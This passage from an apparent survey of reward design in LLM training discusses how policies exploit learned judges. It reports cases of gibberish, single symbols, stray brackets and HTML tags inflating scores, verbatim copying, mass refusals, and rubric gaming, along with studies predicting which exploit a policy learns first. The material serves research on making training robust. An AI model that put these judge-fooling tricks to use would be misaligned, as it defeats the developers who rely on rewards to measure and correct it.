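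Whether two texts count as duplicates also depends on the model being trained. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the direction in which a text would push a model's parameters with the directions for its translations. In weaker models, a translation's direction was often no closer to the original's than that of an unrelated English text, but in more capable models it was consistently closer, so the translation acted more like a copy. A threshold that suits a small model may therefore let through too much repetition for a large one.

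Kazdan and colleagues also found that near-duplicates build up faster than expected once a collection is large enough, and that model-written collections reach this point at about a tenth of the size. They studied pre-training data, but much post-training data is also model-written.

### Saving compute and protecting tests

Some duplicate removal has little to do with a judge. OmniEdu selects examples early so that an expensive judge doesn't have to score tens of thousands of similar ones. In pre-training, developers remove copies partly so that the model doesn't spend computing time on text it has already learned. *FineWeb2* (2025) states this purpose directly.

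Similar tools can remove test questions from training data, so that a model doesn't get a misleadingly high score by memorising them. Duplicate removal compares training examples with each other and keeps one of each group, while this process compares them with a benchmark and should remove every match.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures overlap differently, by calculating the share of a test question's word sequences that occur in a training document. If a question has 50 such sequences and all of them appear in a document with 5,000, this share is 100%, but the ordinary overlap between the two texts is only 1%, so a duplicate filter would miss the question.

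Neither saving compute nor protecting tests implies distrust of a judge.

### Effects on trained models

Few published tests examine duplicate removal on post-training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed one in *OpenThoughts*. They built training sets of 31,600 examples from mathematics, science or coding questions and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They compared no duplicate removal, exact matching and "fuzzy" matching by shared characters, and had a stronger model write 1, 4 or 16 answers to each question. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

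| Questions | Answers per question | No removal | Exact | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 38.8 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 36.0 |
| Science | 1 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Science | 4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| Science | 16 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

Guha and colleagues see no clear trend across the three subjects. Exact matching scored highest in all three mathematics comparisons, though several of the scores have standard errors above one point. In science the differences were small, and in coding the scores with 4 or 16 answers all fell between 40.6 and 41.3. Fuzzy matching, the stricter rule, gave no consistent benefit in any subject. The final data set used exact matching for mathematics and science and no matching for coding.

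This experiment removed repeated questions before the answers existed, so no judge's score decided which copy survived. It doesn't test Llama 3's procedure. Meta published no comparison with and without that procedure, so the size of its effect is unknown.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) offers indirect evidence from a cruder remedy, which fills half of the training set with the highest-scoring examples and the other half with randomly chosen ones. This mix beat using only the highest-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning setups, which is too close to an even split to settle much.

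Pre-training offers more evidence, but it is mixed. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that performance fell without duplicate removal by meaning, and attributes this to pages built from the same template. But in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing near-duplicate documents lowered the average score slightly, from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated passages within documents worked better. Keeping exactly one copy of each passage gave 52.14, while letting the number of copies vary gave about 52.9. Some repetition evidently helps, perhaps because people repeat what is important.

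### Repetition within a group of answers

Reinforcement learning has no finished data set to clean, so developers build the rule against duplicates into the reward. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) lowers the reward of an answer that resembles the others in its group. A related method sets the reward to q × (1 + λD), where q is the judge's score, D is the answer's average distance from the rest of its group, and λ sets the size of the bonus for being different.

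Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that group-relative training weakens such bonuses and can cancel them. Suppose a group has two answers that both score 0.8, with λ = 2. If they are completely different (D = 1), each gets 2.4. If they are copies (D = 0), each gets 0.8. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so subtracting the group's average leaves an advantage of zero, and the policy gets no credit for writing two different good answers.

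They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model with open-ended prompts and a reward model as the judge. After training in groups of two, the number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.33 to 2.65, even though the reward included the bonus. Meanwhile, the quality score of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04, so anyone looking at single answers would have seen only improvement. The trained model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts when asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50. Increasing λ made the answers more alike, because it also magnified differences in the judge's scores.

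Gao and colleagues' correction rewards each answer according to how much it changes the group's average reward. With this correction, the model gave 4.56 distinct answers, and its first answer had a quality score of 8.51. Larger groups also increased the number of distinct answers under the ordinary method, but only to 3.51 with eight answers per group.

Agreement between answers can also be useful. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bonus to answers whose reasoning resembles that of the rest of the group, but only after a check has confirmed that the final answer is correct. The check is needed because wrong answers can resemble each other too. If a learned judge replaced this check, a mistake that the judge accepted would earn more reward the more often the policy repeated it.

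## Gates that overrule or replace the judge

The correctness check behind the agreement bonus is a gate because it can withhold the whole bonus. A penalty p is weaker because it only lowers the judge's score s to s − p, so an answer that breaks the rule can still beat the rest of its group if s is high enough. A gate that caps the score at c gives the answer min(s, c), so it can't get more than c, however high the judge scored it. Other gates withhold the score entirely, as in Intuit's financial-advice system, where the rubric score counts only if the recommendation passes a safety check.

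### Limiting the score of unsupported answers

*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a Python library for training and testing agents, which are language models that use tools such as a search engine. These agents often answer from passages they find in a collection of documents. An LLM judge may reward a fluent answer that has no basis in those passages, so AgentTune includes a rule that caps the judge's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with them.

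Suppose a judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the first is invented. The table shows the answers' advantages with no rule, with a penalty of 0.3 on the invented answer, and with AgentTune's limit. All three cases use the version of group-relative training that only subtracts the mean.

| Judge's score | Advantage, no rule | Advantage, penalty of 0.3 | Advantage, limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
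| 0.9 (invented) | +0.3 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.075 | +0.175 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.125 | −0.025 |

Training still encourages the invented answer under the penalty but discourages it under the limit, and the limit would discourage it just as strongly if the judge had scored it 1.0. A penalty of 0.7 would have had the same effect here, but only because 0.9 − 0.7 happens to be 0.2.

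The limit has two side effects that a fixed penalty doesn't. If all four answers trigger the rule, each gets 0.2 and every advantage is zero, whereas an equal penalty would have preserved the judge's ranking. That is fine if all four are invented, but if the rule has misfired, the policy learns nothing from the question. Also, because the limit is well above zero, an invented answer can still score best in its group on a hard question. If three honest attempts score only 0.1 each, an invented answer limited to 0.2 has an advantage of +0.075. Setting its score to zero would have made that −0.075.

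A few copied words are enough to get past the gate. Suppose the retrieved text reads "Either party may terminate this agreement on ninety days' notice," and the question asks how long the notice period is. The invented answer "The agreement requires 30 days" shares "agreement" and "days" with the text, so it keeps the judge's score. The correct answer "Three months" shares no words with the text, so it can't score above 0.2. An honest "I couldn't find it" after a failed search may hit the same limit. If common words like "this" and "on" count as shared vocabulary, nearly every English answer longer than a few words will pass.

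A policy rewarded through this gate would only need to learn to quote a little. Requiring more overlap would make that harder but would also reject more correct paraphrases. The rule is meant to test whether the passages support the answer, and testing that requires a language model as judge again.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend their judge mainly for evaluating finished agents, so the gate would usually affect a reported score. They object to using the judge in training because calling an outside model for every answer is slow and improves the reward only slightly, and they offer a small classifier instead. They also protect the judge in other ways, such as varying its prompt at random so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. This makes the judge harder to fool, and the vocabulary rule limits the damage if it is fooled anyway.

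### DeepSeek's reasons for using rules

Some developers go further and remove the learned judge from the reward. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. Programs graded its mathematics and code, and the model earned a second, equally weighted reward for marking off its reasoning with the required tags. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the journal version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with these rules as the only reward.

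*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them also takes substantial computing resources and complicates training. Only the first is about distrust of the judge's scores. The second would apply even to a judge that started out accurate, because a reward model fitted to the policy's early answers may need retraining as those answers change, while a program that compares two numbers doesn't need it.

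DeepSeek's researchers did use a learned judge on reasoning tasks when they selected training examples. They sampled answers from a partly trained R1 and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. For some questions that rules could not grade, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and had it judge whether the model's answer was correct. This fits their worry about reward hacking, because the judge graded a fixed set of answers. For tasks like writing, where they had no reliable signal, they relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

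DeepSeek's other reports show that it kept using learned judges for open-ended work. Before R1, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described having the model itself judge answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per verdict. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score on RewardBench from 87.0 to 89.6. Post-training in *DeepSeek-V4* largely follows that of V3.2, its predecessor, and still uses rules or test cases wherever they work. For everything else, the policy judges its own answers, and DeepSeek trains it by reinforcement learning to judge better.

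This partly addresses R1's second objection, because the judge improves along with the policy and needs no separate retraining. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. But a model that judges its own answers may miss the errors it tends to make.

### A judge that could see the correct answer

A reference answer makes judging much easier. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter judge from DeepSeek was more than 90% accurate on tasks with known answers when it could see those answers. But a judge that is accurate on a fixed test may not stay accurate once a policy is training against it.

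In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models, first with a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one and then with an LLM judge. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning and response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5.

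The judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to inflate its scores by writing excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

| Reward | Added restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule | none | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule | gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% |
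| LLM judge | none | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge | gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without any restraint, the larger policy lost nearly all of its ability to answer these problems. The judge was given the correct number every time, and one line of code could have compared it with the policy's answer.

The last two rows show attempts to protect the judge without a gate. A KL penalty keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. The gradient penalty, which is what Ackermann and colleagues propose, has the policy maximise

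J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average reward, ‖∇J‖ measures how steeply J changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that tricks like odd brackets tend to work only for very particular outputs, so they form narrow peaks in the reward, and penalising steepness steers the policy away from them. It helped a great deal, but even with it, both policies did worse with the judge than with the plain rule.

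The experiment used a very weak judge, and the researchers found that stronger judges gave better results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge can fail even when it is given the answer, but it doesn't show how often a current judge would fail this way.

Rules can also distort training even when they score outputs correctly. When the reward combined correctness with formatting, the unrestrained 0.5B policy focused too much on formatting, which was easier. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5B policy trained with the rule alone got slightly worse at the hardest problems after step 250 while still improving on some of the easier ones.

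### Correct answers that rules reject

GSM8K suits rules unusually well because its answers are plain numbers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rules on answers that can take more forms. They collected model answers to questions from four mathematics data sets and had GPT-4o label each one correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three widely used checking programs on one strong model's answers.

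When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct at least about 99% of the time. But the simplest program, which mainly compares strings of text, accepted only 78% to 92% of the correct answers, depending on the data set. The two that can interpret mathematical notation accepted 86% to 95%. In one rejected answer, the model wrote 45° where the reference had π/4, which is the same angle. In another, the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula. On general science questions, the three programs accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers.

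How rejecting a correct answer affects training depends on the other answers in its group. Suppose four answers are all correct, but three give 45° and one gives π/4. The rule scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1, so after subtracting the mean, the first three have advantages of −0.25 and the last has +0.75. The policy learns to use radians, which does little harm. If all four had given 45°, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

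Huang and colleagues also found that the programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. They attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers are harder to match. A rule that worked well early in a project can therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

### Running the rule first

To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues combined a rule with a learned judge. The rule runs first, and the judge checks only the answers that the rule rejects. The reward is 1 if either accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The rule still overrules the judge, but in the opposite direction from AgentTune's limit. It protects correct answers that the judge might reject, but it doesn't stop the judge from accepting nonsense, because nonsense fails the rule and goes to the judge.

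With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, the system accepted 96.8% of correct answers on the DeepScaleR data set, compared with 93.5% for the rule alone. The share of accepted answers that were actually correct fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the combined reward averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rule alone. Training with the combined reward took about 26% longer.

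The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model for judging on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. This judge accepted those outputs, so the reward jumped while true accuracy collapsed.

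They repeated the comparison on a second mathematics data set and on general science questions. The table includes another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, which showed no sign of being exploited in any of these runs. Each figure is the best result from its run, so the table does not show the later collapse.

| Training questions | Rule alone | Rule, then general-verifier | Rule, then the exploited judge |
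|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On science, the rule accepted fewer than half of the correct answers, but it still gave better results than adding the exploited judge, which left the model slightly below the 36.4 it scored before training. So a rule that rejects many good answers can be a better reward than a judge with higher measured accuracy. The gain from a judge that resisted exploitation was also largest on science. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong learned judge becomes much more important when answers are harder to verify.

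It is hard to tell in advance which judges will resist fake answers. Using 471 problems, Huang and colleagues measured how often judges accepted 13 kinds of fake answer, including single symbols, gibberish and text claiming to be correct. Symbols alone fooled a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 44% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but specialising in mathematics seemed to hurt. Averaged over all 13 kinds, the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted 12.0% of the fakes, compared with 1.2% for the general model of the same size.

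The ordinary 1.5B judge that had worked well in training accepted more than 20% of the fake answers in each of several categories, and general-verifier accepted 22% of answers that began with a misleading claim. The policies exploited neither judge during training, perhaps because they were too weak to find these flaws. A successful training run is therefore limited evidence that a judge is safe with a stronger policy.

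The most resistant judges were two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Neither accepted more than about 1% of the fakes in the main categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead with a fake answer. When they trained a policy with the larger xVerify model behind the rule, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

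The amount of text given to a judge may also matter. The ordinary 1.5B judge received only the final answer and the reference, while the judge that failed on GSM8K also received the policy's reasoning, which gave the policy more ways to exploit it. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate this effect, but limiting the judge's input takes almost no effort.

### What a gate costs

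A gate rejects some correct answers, and a rough count can show whether a better judge would be worthwhile. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. A rule that accepts 95% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones rejects 30 correct answers. Suppose a judge then checks all 430 rejected answers and accepts 60% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. It recovers 18 correct answers but lets in 8 wrong ones, which is a small benefit for 430 calls to the judge.

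If the rule recognises only 47% of correct answers, as one program did on science questions, it rejects 318 of them. The same judge now recovers about 191 of those and still accepts only 8 wrong answers, using 718 calls, so it is clearly worth having. But if the policy learns a trick that fools the judge 30% of the time and uses it in all 400 wrong answers, the judge accepts 120 of them, and training will make the trick more common. The rule's losses don't grow this way, because a policy can't gain reward by having its correct answers rejected.

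A gate therefore does the least harm when it tests for something that every good answer must have. A program that doesn't compile can't be a correct solution, however well a judge rates it, so a gate on compiling rejects no correct solutions. It also saves calls to the judge. Matching a reference answer nearly meets this standard when answers are single numbers, but falls well short when they are formulas or sentences. Rules can serve as the whole reward only if every answer that passes them is good. The keyword reward didn't meet this condition, because it accepted self-contradictory explanations.

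Sharing vocabulary with the retrieved text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good answer. A team that still wants to use such a rule can read a sample of the answers that the judge scored high and the gate marked down, and count how many are good and how many are errors that the gate caught. If many are good, the team can send flagged answers to a stricter judge instead, as Wang and colleagues did with their phrase search.

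## What happens after one exploit is blocked

A gate or penalty removes the reward for one exploit, but the policy keeps training against the same judge, which still has its other weaknesses. The policy may learn another exploit, changing the type of failure without improving the answers. Or the remaining exploits may be rarer or less harmful, so the answers improve even though some exploitation continues. The judge's score can rise in both cases, so an independent check is needed to tell them apart.

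### Which exploit a policy learns first

A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict a policy's first exploit before training starts. They calculate a pattern's *exposure*,

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of responses that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1 rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses earns about 1.2. The second is the worse flaw in the judge, but training reinforces the first about five times as often.

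To test this, they trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a learned judge comparing each answer with the correct one. A separate program, which did not affect the reward, checked which answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of fake answer, the 13 that Huang and colleagues had used to test judges and one more. The policy produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with some replaced by fakes. Each kind of fake made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They varied which kinds got the larger shares from run to run, regardless of how easily each kind fooled the judge.

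The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs across seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited earlier. According to a curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to these runs, a pattern with an exposure of 6 takes hold at around step 45 and one with an exposure of 3 at around step 90, though the actual step can be about half or twice the predicted one.

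All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. Suppose a judge accepts two of the eight answers to a hard problem and six of the eight to an easy one. Group-relative training then gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.73 on the hard problem and 0.58 on the easy one. A fake answer that fools the judge therefore has three times as much effect on the hard problem, where honest attempts usually fail, as on the easy one.

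Exposure also helps explain why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues saw this when a policy learned to fool their fine-tuned judge but not the ordinary model it was built from. Lyu and colleagues trained copies of the same policy against each judge. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the ordinary one in only one. The fine-tuned judge graded real answers more accurately, but it accepted two of the planted patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the ordinary judge.

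### Blocking one pattern by rule

Lyu and colleagues then repeated four of the runs with a gate that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. They recorded their predictions beforehand.

In two of these runs, the gate blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy first exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited first without the gate. A team that tested its judge on a list of fake answers might well write a rule like this, but the rule would have blocked something the policy wasn't about to learn.

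In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. All four runs still ended in exploitation.

The fitted curve suggests why the delays were so short. If the blocked pattern has an exposure of 6, blocking it delays exploitation by about 9 steps when the next pattern has an exposure of 5, and by about 46 when the next has an exposure of 3. The value of a gate therefore depends on the next exploit, which developers can't identify by studying only the one they are blocking. Among 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 13 where some pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the other 8. Keeping a run of this length safe probably required blocking every pattern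 above roughly that level.

The predictions held in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure never took hold, because the judge accepted it only 30% of the time while accepting 26% of all the policy's answers. A pattern that does barely better than its group's average gains almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that takes this into account,

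p × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With q at 26%, the part after p is 0.09 for a pattern accepted 30% of the time and 1.46 for one accepted 90% of the time. This explains why the predicted pattern stayed rare, although the adjusted score also picked the wrong winner in that run.

The same reasoning explains why one exploit can replace another without any filter. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the group's average approaches the exploit's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can spread. In six runs, including one with a gate, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. So blocking the most accepted pattern may prevent the second exploit even if it does nothing about the first.

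The experiment was small, with four gated runs and one small policy. The researchers had planted every pattern they were looking for, and their detectors recognised those patterns almost perfectly, whereas an ordinary keyword rule misses variants. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives the general finding some independent support. It concludes that a policy exploits a verifier's leniency towards behaviour the policy can reach. In one test, the verifier measured only recall, and the policy responded by citing more. The policy's score from the verifier reached 0.974, but its true score ended at 0.692, down from 0.731 before training.

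### Penalties that change during training

If blocking one exploit leads to the next, a team could keep adding filters as new exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* with a method called Dynalize. One language model writes the penalties and another decides when they apply, so the penalties aren't hand-coded. People supply only the instructions for the two models and the size of the deduction.

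Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores from the reward model. It looks for bad habits in the answers that training is about to reinforce and may propose a new penalty, described in a sentence or two. It must have found the habit in answers to at least two different prompts, and a second check discards proposals that an existing penalty already covers. A smaller LLM judge then checks every new answer against the current list. The reward is

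reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty leaves the list when a step passes in which none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote replies to patients, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks served as the independent check, with scales of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing.

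| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, with penalties | Writing, reward model alone | Writing, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score in the run | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The policy trained with the reward model alone scored higher on the reward model but worse on the benchmarks. A team watching the benchmarks could have closed part of the gap late in training without any filter, by stopping at the peak. But the penalties did more than postpone the decline, because the policies trained with them were still ahead of that peak late in training, by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in writing.

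The habits were often trivial. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% when the policy trained on the reward model alone. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added. In creative writing without penalties, almost every story at the end of training contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. As with OpenAI's goblins, a reader would not have noticed the problem from any single story.

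The policy's habits also spread to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Many of the writing prompts came from an online forum, and without penalties, the share of the policy's reasoning that named the forum grew from 1% to 59%.

Over the 200 steps, GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for writing. It was still adding to the counselling list at step 187, so new bad habits were still appearing near the end of the run. But some of the penalties cover similar ground. At least five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations of how a technique or symptom works, and GLM 5.2 added them between steps 25 and 177. Either the policy kept finding versions that the existing wording missed, or the duplicate check let overlapping penalties through. If they do overlap, one explanation that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points.

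By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the listed habits, and the average was over four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two. This is weak evidence of better counselling, since the same judge and penalties had shaped the policy. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks. When two other models regraded the counselling conversations, Dynalize's late lead was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, at least as large as the original 0.45. No other model regraded the writing, and no people rated either task.

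The experiment also doesn't show how much the updating matters, because Baldo and colleagues compared evolving penalties only with no penalties. A fixed list of penalties, used from the first step, might have achieved part of the same gain.

### Retraining the reward model

A penalty corrects a reward model's error from outside, but retraining the reward model might remove the error altogether. Dynalize produces data suitable for retraining, and Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling. They took replies that triggered no penalty and had high scores from the original reward model, and paired them with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one penalty. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 before training a new reward model.

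The policy exploited the new reward model too. The policy's benchmark score rose and then fell, while the score from the reward model kept climbing. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so the team could not have used a standard accuracy test to foresee this or to see that the correction had changed anything.

In a Dynalize run with the new reward model, GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties, most of them different from those on the first list. Some old habits returned, such as asking several questions at once. Most of the original penalties had targeted replies that said too much, but one new penalty targeted replies of a word or two that ended a conversation without acknowledging what the patient had said. The corrective pairs may have taught the reward model to value brevity too highly.

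The difference between the two lists looks like displacement, but it could have other causes. GLM 5.2 receives a small random sample of answers each time, so it might have written a different list on a second run with the *original* reward model. The fall in benchmark scores is stronger evidence that retraining did not solve the problem. Adding penalties to the new reward model again improved the results, so the two corrections can work together.

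### Copying, refusing and saying less

AgentTune's gate limits answers that share no words with the text they should draw on. A policy can also fail by sharing too many words with that text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the fraction of an answer's sentences that a learned checker judged the passages to support.

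The checker nearly always accepts a sentence copied from the passages. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, it rejected the model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the others. A model that copies 40% of its sentences then gets a reward of 0.86, and one that copies 80% gets 0.92, although its own writing is no more reliable.

The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained this model on the reward alone, and when they added one of two defences, a KL penalty or a penalty on copied text. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it on the basis of the question alone. For example, if someone asks when a treaty was signed, "The treaty was signed" is true but doesn't answer the question.

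| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Answers matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

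The copy penalty cut copied text to less than a third of its original share, as its designers intended. But the model then refused most questions, and its answers matched the reference less often than with no defence. The KL penalty held copying steady and did much less damage, though refusals more than doubled. These two defences led to at least one such shortcut in about nine out of ten cases across the models and question sets that Pham and colleagues tested.

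*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found that penalizing one kind of gaming can increase another. The models again answered from retrieved text, but their reward came from word-based measures that take little compute and imitate LLM judges' criteria. Nagori trained them with and without a cleaning step and with and without a formatting penalty, using six matched random seeds. The verbatim copying rate was 0.99 with the formatting penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone. One plausible reason is that copied passages are already well formatted, so they avoid the penalty while scoring well for overlap with the source.

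Copying made the models less accurate. On a set of medical research questions, the untrained models were right 51% of the time and the trained ones 21%, counting only answers that a model stated itself. A common LLM-judge measure of faithfulness would not have been a reliable warning, because it returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily. Some models also gamed the reward by repeating the question inside tags, but this didn't reduce their accuracy. The experiment shows displacement under a word-based reward, with no learned judge in the training, so it is only indirect evidence about filters around judges.

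Pham and colleagues found a rule that avoided all these shortcuts. It gives no credit to a sentence that is copied, empty or unsupported by the passages. They also changed group-relative training so that it compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, because an advantage for the whole answer reinforces its copied and original sentences alike. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, this cut the typical error rate of self-written sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

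The copy test in this method simply counts matching words, much like the copy penalty that failed. It works better here because the other two tests block the ways the policy had got around that penalty. Even so, two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the new ones only about equal to the untrained model's, though better than those from every other training method tried.

### Rubrics that favour worse answers

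The reward in Pham's experiment failed because it measured only support, so a more accurate checker would have rewarded copying just as much.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* documents the same problem with rubrics. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using a strong LLM judge to check each answer against a rubric. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

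On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether a statement is true or forbid something carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The researchers observed these changes together and did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

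*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that a length cap would not be enough, even though the answers became much longer. In that study, rubric training lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0, and making the answers 42% shorter barely changed this score. A shorter answer could still collect points for minor advice while missing the decision that mattered, such as sending the patient to hospital. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria so that each group worked like a small gate, giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in it. Their full method, which also voids a group's credit for specified failures, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

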